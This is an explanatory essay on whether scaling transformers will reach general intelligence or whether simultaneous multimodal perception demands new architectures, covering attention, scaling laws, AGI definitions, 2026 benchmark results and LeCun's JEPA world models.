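# Are transformers and more compute enough for general intelligence, or do parallel senses and continuous output require new architectures?

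## What exactly is in dispute?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. As far as outsiders can tell, nearly all of today's leading language models use the transformer, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Companies have since improved these models largely by scaling them, using more compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) while keeping the basic design. Some researchers and companies expect this approach to lead to AGI. Others think a general intelligence has to take in sight, sound and text together and act while still perceiving, as people do, and that this requires a different design.

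These positions are answers to two questions, though people tend to argue about them as if they were rival answers to one. It helps to know how a transformer works before separating the questions.

### How a transformer writes a sentence

Take the sentence "The glass fell and it broke." Suppose a model has the first five words and has to supply the sixth.

A token is the unit that a model reads or writes. Here each word can count as one token, though real systems split rarer words into pieces. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often a hundred thousand or more, and stores a vector, or long list of numbers, for each. So "The glass fell and it" enters the network as five vectors, plus information about their order. Tokens don't have to be text. Engineers can cut a picture into patches or a recording into short slices, turn each piece into a vector of the right length, and feed those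 in too. The sound of the glass hitting the floor could be a handful of tokens in the same sequence as the words.

On its own, the vector for "it" carries almost no information about what "it" refers to. Attention supplies that. For every token the network computes three more vectors, known as a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of "it" with the key of each token so far, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score, q·k. Then it turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The weight on token j is

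w_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. The result for "it" is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If the weights came out at 0.70 for "glass", 0.15 for "fell" and 0.15 for the other three tokens together (invented numbers, but plausible ones), the new vector for "it" would hold mostly information about the glass.

A large model does this many times. Each layer runs several sets of queries, keys and values side by side, then processes each position separately, and the model stacks dozens of these layers. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass. The model then uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 0.6 for "broke", 0.2 for "shattered" and almost 0 for "sang". If the system picks "broke", it adds that token to the sequence and runs another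 forward pass to predict the next one. Every pass goes through the same layers, whether the next token is easy or hard to predict. That is one reason models do better on difficult problems when they first write reasoning tokens, text for their own use, which gives them more passes before they have to answer.

Training uses the same prediction, but with the correct next token already known. If the model gave "broke" a probability p, the penalty is −ln p, so a probability of 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.51 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Because the computation at each token uses only that token and earlier ones, the network can make all five predictions in the sentence ("glass" after "The", "fell" after "The glass", and so on) in a single pass. The chips used for training handle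 this parallel work well, which is a large part of why scaling the transformer was practical. Developers usually add further training afterwards, for instance by rewarding good answers. The parameters then stay fixed in ordinary use, so a model that processes the text about the broken glass today keeps nothing from it tomorrow unless the text, or a note about it, is supplied again as input.

The last component is the key-value cache. When the model continues from "broke", the keys and values of the five earlier tokens stay the same because they don't depend on later tokens. The system therefore stores them and computes only what is new. The cache grows with every token, which becomes a problem for a model meant to listen all day.

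Most models are turn-based. They read a complete input, then write a complete output, and take in nothing new while writing. If the glass bounced while such a model was halfway through the sentence, the model would still write "broke". A person telling the story as it happened would stop and say something else. A full-duplex model, which keeps taking in input while it produces output, could in principle do the same.

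### Two claims and the premise between them

One claim is that scaled transformers will reach AGI, which is about whether a particular design is enough. The other is that AGI requires a system to take in and produce several modalities (text, sound, video, movement) at the same time. This describes what an AGI must be able to do, without specifying a design. The Dwarkesh Podcast listed "Do we need new architectures?" and "Multimodality" as separate topics, half an hour apart, in its interview with Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. It seems right to separate them.

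A need for simultaneous senses would rule out transformers only if no transformer, however it is trained and given its inputs, could handle simultaneous streams well enough. That might be true, but it is an engineering claim that needs its own evidence. Without that claim, either answer to whether general intelligence needs simultaneous senses is compatible with either answer to whether transformers are enough.

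Scaling transformers could be enough for AGI even if AGI needs live senses, provided a large transformer can process sound and video in short slices. Scaling would also be enough if a turn-based transformer that reads, reasons and writes at a human level counts as AGI, and in that case AGI wouldn't need to perceive and respond at the same time. But if live perception is essential and transformers are too slow or retain too little information to manage it, scaling them won't be enough.

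Both claims could also be false, because AGI might need something that transformers lack at any scale and that is unrelated to the senses. Lasting memory is the obvious candidate. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities, and both models got zero for storing new information long-term, despite two years of progress between them. This is weak evidence against the transformer, because the paper suggests a possible remedy, a module that continually adjusts the model's weights, and a transformer with that module added would still be a transformer.

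The claim about simultaneity is stronger than the claim that AGI must be multimodal. A turn-based model is multimodal if it can receive a photograph of the glass, a recording of the crash and a written question in one prompt, but it still perceives nothing while it answers. The word "requires" is also ambiguous. It can mean that live perception is part of what the word AGI covers, which is settled by choosing a definition, or that no system could become generally intelligent without it, which only experiments could settle.

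### What "new architecture" can mean

The phrase has at least three uses, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

Sometimes "new architecture" means a new core network, the main network between the input encoders and the output decoders. This kind of change replaces attention itself. Hybrid models make part of this change by replacing some attention layers with layers whose memory has a fixed size, so the model doesn't have to keep every token since the glass fell.

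Sometimes "a new architecture" means a new way of getting streams in and out. The core can stay a transformer while engineers divide time into slices of, say, a fifth of a second and interleave the tokens. Each slice contains a little incoming sound, a little video and a little outgoing speech. The core network still processes one sequence. The sound of the impact would come between "it" and the next word, early enough to affect that word.

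Sometimes a "new architecture" means a new arrangement of several models, none of which needs a new internal design. A fast foreground model could keep up the conversation about the glass while a slower background model works out whether the insurance covers it.

The claim that scaled transformers will reach AGI is about the core network. It is compatible with new input and output designs and new arrangements of models, as long as the networks inside are transformers. The claim that AGI needs simultaneous modalities applies most directly to input and output, since a strictly turn-based design can't meet that requirement. A clever arrangement of models might also meet it. This second claim counts against transformers only with the extra premise that they can't support simultaneous modalities.

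Changes outside the core can matter a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments and infer the goals without written instructions. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard test setup, and that the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

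Should the higher score count as the model's own? In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for judging the whole system, including its built-in tools and modules. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. But their practical argument is hard to dismiss, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work inside, and the parts may be difficult to separate. This makes the claim about transformers harder to test, since a company could announce an AGI and leave outsiders unsure what its core network was.

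The word "transformer" also has no sharp definition. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that gains in algorithmic efficiency have come largely from many small changes that add up, and much less from breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. Today's transformers therefore differ in many details from the 2017 original, and it is partly a matter of taste whether a hybrid that keeps a quarter of its attention layers still counts as one. It may be more useful to ask how big a change is. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, in AI Frontiers, distinguishes incremental engineering, "standard breakthroughs" such as the first reasoning models of 2024, and paradigm shifts on the scale of pretrained transformers. A core network that displaced the transformer would presumably be a paradigm shift, while a better way of interleaving sound might be incremental engineering, even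 if companies sold both as a "new architecture".

### Do perception and speed count?

Whether AGI needs live senses depends heavily on the definition, and definitions have differed on this from the start. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wrote of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Legg coined the term independently in 2001 for a book Ben Goertzel was preparing. The book's definition is about solving varied problems and learning to solve new ones, and doesn't mention the senses or speed.

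OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Under this definition, perception and speed matter only as far as jobs require them. Driving and nursing do, but a lot of desk work doesn't, and "most" means a system could fall short in some jobs and still qualify. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it declared that the AGI era had probably begun and stressed the model's ability to operate browsers, spreadsheets and other software. Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out that neither Huang nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, named a definition or a test, so their statements do little to settle either claim.

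Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, sets a broader standard, which Bauschard (2026) reports in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* as the full range of human cognitive capabilities, with reasonable consistency across them. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, gives a slightly looser version, human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. The full range includes perception if perception counts as cognitive, and Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind do count it. Their ten faculties include perception and generation, which covers speech and even motor movements. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they want evaluators to measure it everywhere, since a self-driving car that identifies a hazard too late has not really succeeded. Hassabis himself has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew around 1910 could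 arrive at general relativity, which, oddly, requires neither senses nor speed.

Legg uses a lower bar, "minimal AGI". According to The Decoder, this is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while "full AGI" would extend to exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg co-wrote, sets the bar at median human level on most cognitive tasks. A system with poor hearing might still qualify, since the definition requires only "most" tasks. It would be less likely to pass the test Legg proposes. In that test, a system first has to pass a full set of typical human tasks, and then human teams with complete access spend months looking for weaknesses. Those teams would surely try interrupting the system.

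Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI most explicitly, as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, each worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results.

| Definition | Perception | Speed |
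|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Where the work needs it | Where the work needs it |
| Full range of human cognition (Hassabis) | Yes, if it counts as cognitive | Not stated |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Where typical tasks need it | Not stated, though testers could probe it |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Yes: vision 10%, hearing 10% | Yes: 10% |

In vision, perceiving images and video accounts for 4 points, generating them for 3, visual reasoning for 2 and scanning a scene for 1. In hearing, speech recognition gets 4 points, the quality and responsiveness of the system's voice gets 3, and rhythm, musical judgment and distinguishing speech sounds get 1 each. Working memory includes another 8 points for holding sounds and images in mind and connecting them. Speed has ten tests worth 1 point each, from reading and arithmetic to reaction time and moving a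 mouse pointer. A system that handled only text could therefore reach roughly 72%, minus any points lost on speed tests that use pictures or sound.

The published scores are now history, but they show where the gaps were:

| | Weight | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| All ten abilities | 100% | 27% | 57% |

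GPT-5 got full marks for speech recognition and none for visual reasoning. It scored no higher than GPT-4 on speed, where both earned points for reading, writing and arithmetic but none for reaction time. Genewein and colleagues note that language models can take in several books in seconds. But live interaction depends on a different skill, responding promptly to something that has just happened.

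There seems to be no published score for any model later than GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition shows only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, when run with the software that lets it work as an agent. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on the original scores, which shouldn't be read as a description of current systems.

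Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights in the scoring. A system with 90% on speed and nothing on long-term memory would still get 9 points for speed, and it is doubtful that anyone should call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly argues that adding up scores lets excellence in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this and recommend reporting the whole profile. If these criticisms are right, the total score overstates how close a model is to AGI when it is superb at mathematics but nearly blind.

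The definition also covers fewer physical and sensory abilities than the theory behind it. According to the coevolution paper, Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory domains from a standard list of sixteen. They did this deliberately, to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. A system that can't feel touch or move could therefore score 100%.

Very little of the score depends on doing several things at once. One working-memory test, the dual n-back, has the system monitor a stream of images and a stream of sounds together and report when either repeats an earlier item. Part of the voice score is for conversation without long delays or excessive interruptions, and the rhythm test includes humming along to a beat. Even if every point in those three categories counted, they would come to 6 out of 100. But AGI means 100% here, so a system that failed them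 would fall short however well it did elsewhere, and the definition therefore requires some simultaneity by stipulation. It isn't clear how strict the requirement is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition leaves open whether it is enough to perform when prompted, which is all a turn-based model does.

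## What is the case that scaling the transformer is enough?

The case is mostly a track record. Nobody has proved that a large enough transformer becomes generally intelligent, but people who expect it can point to years in which bigger models kept doing more. As a list of premises, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A transformer's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls predictably as developers spend more compute on training.
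2. Models with lower loss have a broader range of abilities.
3. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for succeeding, adds reasoning on top.
4. No ceiling has appeared.

The case for scaling is that loss falls predictably with compute, lower loss brings greater ability, and no ceiling has appeared so far, so further scaling should take transformers to AGI. These premises are not equally well supported. Several teams have checked a formula for how loss falls with compute. The link between loss and ability is much looser, and a ceiling could still appear.

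### What ten times more compute buys

Loss is the penalty −ln p from the previous section, averaged over a large body of text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having finite data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty.

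The formula became known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The published constants were wrong, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They had become suspicious partly because the original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. It turned out that the DeepMind team's fitting software had stopped too early, and that the paper had rounded the constants too coarsely. The corrected version is

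L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. Someone with ten times Chinchilla's budget could therefore multiply both the parameters and the tokens by √10, or about 3.16, which is close to the best split under this fit. The loss before and after would be

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974 (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens)

1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.921 (221 billion parameters, 4.4 trillion tokens)

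Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.053, which is less than 3% of the total loss but a third of the part that training can remove. The next tenfold increase would lower it by only 0.035.

Later work has left the basic shape alone. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tried three ways of counting the parameters and got much the same constants each time. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes another fit, using 217 of the smaller training runs. Applying each set of constants to the same tenfold increase gives:

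| Fit | E | a | b | Loss before | Loss after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.693 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 1.921 | 1.854 | 3.5% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 1.817 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.974 | 1.921 | 2.7% |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) | 1.905 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 2.023 | 1.981 | 2.1% |

The fits give similar predictions for the next tenfold step but different estimates of the floor. The law therefore predicts the results of a somewhat larger training run reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to how much improvement is left. It also describes one recipe and one collection of text from 2022, so its constants don't necessarily apply to current models. Every tenfold increase in compute also requires about three times as much text, and the amount people write doesn't grow to match.

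### Why loss doesn't predict particular abilities

A loss of 1.974 means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 13.9% (the geometric mean over all tokens). At a loss of 1.921, the probability is about 14.6%. Even this small difference might matter, because an average can hide larger differences on some tokens.

The scaling law predicts how much the loss will fall, but not which tokens the model will get better at predicting. Suppose one token in a hundred decides whether an answer is right. The same fall in loss could come from making every correct token about 5% likelier, or from raising the probability of only the decisive tokens from 0.5% to 98%. Users might notice very little in the first case, but in the second the model would correctly answer questions it used to get wrong.

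On long tasks, a small, smooth improvement in accuracy per step can look like a sudden new ability, and someone who tests only whole tasks won't expect it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred-step task without an error about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time.

A model can also reach low loss without learning an accurate representation of the world. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes two experiments with different results. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. The model formed an internal representation of the board. Other researchers later trained transformers that predicted driving directions in New York City almost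 perfectly, but the models' internal street map was full of impossible routes.

So lower loss has generally brought broader ability in the past, but nobody can predict a particular ability from the loss curve. People who defend the link between loss and ability usually cite this history. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, used the term "bitter lesson" for the pattern that general methods that exploit more computation have tended to beat systems into which researchers built their own understanding of a problem. This pattern is a good reason to be suspicious of clever hand-designed alternatives, but a weaker reason to favour transformers, since it would apply equally to any other general method that makes good use of compute. Sutton now argues that AI systems should learn from their own experience instead of from human knowledge, as The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line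 of sight" to AGI* reports.

### What reinforcement learning added

After a model has learned from text, developers give it practice tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding problems and mathematical proofs. If an attempt passes, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make similar attempts more likely. The model writes reasoning tokens as it works, so it can learn which reasoning steps tend to lead to correct answers. Transformer credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

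The past year's results are hard to reconcile with a plateau. François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that a system hasn't seen before. In the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, the winning entry scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%.

Models improved faster on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the leading AI models, scored 0.50%, as R&D World reports. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a run that cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With OpenAI's adapter, which raised the score to 99.9%, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% on the standard setup.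 The September results showed that the low scores in March did not mean transformers had hit a limit.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a set of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. This is about as strong as benchmark evidence gets, but mathematics is also ideal for this kind of training because a program can often check the answer.

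Long software tasks give less clear evidence, because the length of the tasks a model can complete overstates how long it can work unsupervised. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of human labour. But over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

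Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a similarly mixed result when it tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, although two of them lead Epoch's own index of general capability, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, had predicted something like this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the ARC-AGI result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected the model to do best where answers can be verified and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended work. He also felt vindicated, because he has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and Astra solved the puzzles by writing compact symbolic descriptions of each environment. It seems to me at least as natural to count Astra's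 use of these descriptions in favour of scaling.

 As far as outsiders know, OpenAI built no symbolic module into the model, which would mean that training alone produced the habit.

The absence of a ceiling shows that progress had not already stopped. It gives little evidence about whether progress will continue, partly because a test can't measure further improvement once models score 100%.

### A weak spot: judging research proposals

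If general ability rises with scale, a model that leads on most tests should do at least respectably on a new one. This prediction fails on *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), where a model has to pick which of two research proposals experienced AI safety researchers preferred. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test includes only judgments they held with strong confidence and proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

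The team estimates that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of agents. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the top score is barely distinguishable from chance.

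Baig and colleagues thought future models might close the gap, since Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different prompts. When both proposals answered the same prompt, the models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it.

Models have done better on other tests of research judgment. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on "experimental research taste", and GPT-6.2 Astra has the top score among the models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) warns that leaked answers may account for some of this score and that the test may measure experimental design more than taste. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) cite analyses that now put AI above a human expert baseline on this kind of taste. In their own test in political science, the newest models designed better studies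 than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

The most likely explanation is that models are good at working out how to answer a question but much worse at telling which questions are worth asking. Training with rewards that a program can check would produce this pattern, because no program can check whether a research idea was worth pursuing. TASTE is a small test, though, and its answer key consists of opinions from one research community. Its results are evidence against the idea that ability rises evenly with scale, but only weak evidence against the transformer design, since nobody has shown that a different kind of network does better.

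### Brockman's bet, and why Sora lost out

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the most confident statement of the case in April 2026, in an interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He declared the debate about how far text models can go over: "it is going to go to AGI". He said OpenAI had "line of sight" to much better models that year. As evidence, he mentioned a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time, gave it to a model and had a solution twelve hours later.

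Brockman used "text models" to mean something broader than text. He described two-way speech as "not a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, because it's all one model with slight adjustments. ChatGPT's image generator also runs on the GPT architecture. In the previous section's terms, he thinks live conversation needs changes to input and output, and perhaps some extra training, but no change to the core network.

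Brockman put Sora, OpenAI's video generator, on the branch of world models and diffusion models, and said that OpenAI had built it "in a very different way". A GPT model produces its output one token after another, while a diffusion model starts with random noise and cleans up the whole clip over many steps. The two are trained differently and run on different software, so improvements to one don't automatically carry over to the other.

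The original Sora still uses a transformer. OpenAI described it in 2024 as a diffusion transformer, meaning that a transformer removes the noise. The two branches differ mainly in what the network learns to do and how it generates its output.

OpenAI shut Sora down because it didn't have enough compute for both Sora and its text models. Brockman said the company didn't have enough compute to fully supply even its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. He called the choice a matter of "sequencing and timing", and research on Sora continues for robotics. The shutdown is therefore only weak evidence that video models are a dead end. When Kantrowitz asked whether the company might miss something by concentrating on text models, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes".

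Brockman's confidence deserves some weight, since he sees models before the public does. But he also runs a company that needs investors to believe him, and he didn't define AGI. His claim is more modest if AGI means doing most economically valuable work, as in OpenAI's charter, than if it means the full range of human cognition. The Decoder notes that prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, don't accept that scaling language models is enough.

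### How much of the progress came from scale?

Brockman also said in the same interview that progress is "no longer just about the model. It's about the harness", the software that supplies a model with context, connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. His remark points to the main objection to the scaling argument, which is that recent gains don't show that more compute is enough if they came from new training methods and better software.

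The same model, Astra, took ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses, which makes the harness's effect unusually easy to measure. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. OpenAI's adapter, which also saves the model's reasoning, added 37 percentage points. The new model probably accounts for more of the rise since March than the adapter does, because Astra's score with the standard harness was already some 62 points above the best score that month. The conclusion in the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far.

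But OpenAI attributes the new model, Astra, to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and doesn't say how much each contributed.

There is similar evidence from mathematics. Scientific American describes a test of AI systems in which the best performer, IMProofBench, was built on the same ChatGPT model as its rivals. When that model got stuck, it could query a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini. The system solved six or seven problems out of ten. Some queries cost almost $1,000 and still produced a wrong answer, so the better software was also a way of using more compute.

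The year's gains in the ARC-AGI-2 competition probably came mostly from better methods. Faisal attributes them to symbolic reasoning and to adaptation during the test. The winning systems have to run offline, and they are unlikely to have simply used much larger models than the year before.

The best-known estimate, published by researchers at Epoch AI in 2024, attributes 60 to 95% of the improvement in language models between 2012 and 2023 to greater scale, and 5 to 40% to better algorithms. It predates reasoning models, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable breakdown for the period since. One may not be possible. Reinforcement learning works better on a model that has already learned a lot, and it uses a great deal of compute itself, so whether its gains count as "scale" or "method" is partly a matter of definition.

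Defenders of the transformer can fairly reply that these new methods still run on transformers. Reinforcement learning changes a network's parameters but not its design. An adapter that saves a model's reasoning feeds it back to the same network, and the language models in a council are presumably transformers. The objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that more compute is enough, but it weakens the claim that the transformer is enough much less. People often defend the second claim with evidence for the first.

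The reply makes the claim about transformers harder to refute, because if any training method and surrounding software are allowed, nearly every advance will count as support for it. A fair test would need a non-transformer core network with similar compute, data and training that succeeds at something transformers keep failing at.

It's also becoming less clear that the core network is staying the same. According to *GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*, Astra uses a new technique called recurrent depth. In published research, this term usually means running the same layers several times before producing a token, which adds computation without adding parameters or written reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained its version in any detail. A network like that can still use attention throughout, and most people would probably still call it a transformer, but recurrent depth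 changes the core rather than only making it larger. OpenAI has also hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures, according to *Transformer*.

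## What do researchers who want a different design propose, and what has it shown?

Most of the prominent researchers who doubt that scaling is enough would change what a model learns to predict, where its experience comes from, or whether it keeps learning after release, and some would add explicit symbols. They don't propose to replace the transformer, but a smaller group objects to the transformer architecture itself.

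Some of the best-known doubts about scaling don't come with a proposed alternative. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks AI is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", according to the publication Transformer. His doubts are mainly about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict human text. He doesn't expect another hundredfold increase in scale alone to bring a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to 字母榜's Chinese article *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026). That fits the past year fairly well, since much of the progress came from reinforcement learning and better software.

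François Chollet's 2024 claim that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" has held up less well. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated it in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Mike Knoop, who founded the ARC Prize with him, argued in Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, "Scale is not all you need. New ideas are needed." At the time, language models had done poorly for years on Chollet's puzzles, the ARC tests. OpenAI's models have since scored 100% on the third version, with an adapter. Nobody can check how AI would have developed without OpenAI, but the ARC tests no longer show a limit on what language models can do. Knoop could still reply that the models succeeded only after developers taught them to reason at length, which was a new idea.

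### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has proposed the most developed alternative. Before leaving Meta in 2025, he argued that making language models bigger would not by itself produce human-level AI, according to the publication Transformer. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models, which predict how an environment will change, often in response to an action.

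His approach starts from a problem with predicting video. A language model can handle uncertainty about the next word because its vocabulary is finite, so it can give "broke" a probability of 0.6 and "shattered" 0.2. Possible video frames are too numerous to list in this way. A model that has to predict every pixel in a video of a falling glass can't determine where each splinter will land, so training penalises it for errors it couldn't have avoided.

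LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a vector that represents the missing part of a scene, and never the pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained the best-known version on over a million hours of internet video. One training step goes like this:

1. The system cuts a clip into blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them.
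2. An encoder, E, turns the visible blocks, x, into vectors.
3. A predictor, P, takes those vectors and markers for the hidden positions, Δ, and predicts a vector for each hidden block.
4. A second encoder, Ē, processes the video with nothing hidden, y, and its vectors for the hidden blocks serve as the correct answers.
5. The training algorithm adjusts E and P to bring the predictions closer to the answers.

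The loss for the hidden blocks is

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

The bars mean that the algorithm adds up the absolute differences between corresponding entries. The vectors used in practice have over a thousand entries, but in an example with three, if the correct vector were (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and the prediction were (0.1, −0.4, 1.1), the loss would be 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4.

The "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which prevents the algorithm from adjusting Ē to make its outputs easier to predict. Without some protection, the encoder could output the same vector for every video, which would make the predictions perfect but leave the vectors with no information. This failure is known as collapse. To guard against it, the weights of Ē are a slowly moving average of E's weights. A newer version called LeWorldModel drops the second encoder and adds a loss term that penalises collapse directly. *Flow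 Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) applies LeWorldModel to robot planning.

Since the loss doesn't measure pixel error, the encoder can ignore the splinters and keep the path of the glass. Some evidence suggests that this helps. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, describes a study which found that learning to predict, rather than to reconstruct the input, made video models' internal vectors informative about actions.

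### What JEPA has done with robots

To control a robot arm, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. This predictor uses the current frame and a proposed movement to predict the representation of the next frame. A person supplies a photograph of the goal. The system uses the predictor to test 800 movements, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and samples new ones around them. After ten rounds, it moves the arm, captures a new frame and repeats the process.

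They tested it in two laboratories that were absent from the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each. The comparison was with Octo, a model that had learned to imitate demonstrations:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

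A second comparison, with Nvidia's video-generation model Cosmos, bears more directly on LeCun's argument. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each movement and failed every pick-and-place attempt. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per movement, although it considered ten times as many candidates. Cosmos might have done better with more candidates, but planning would then have taken even longer, probably too long to be practical.

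The test conditions favored V-JEPA 2, though. For pick-and-place, people also supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, and the team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (January 2026) still described the performance of JEPA planners as promising but limited.

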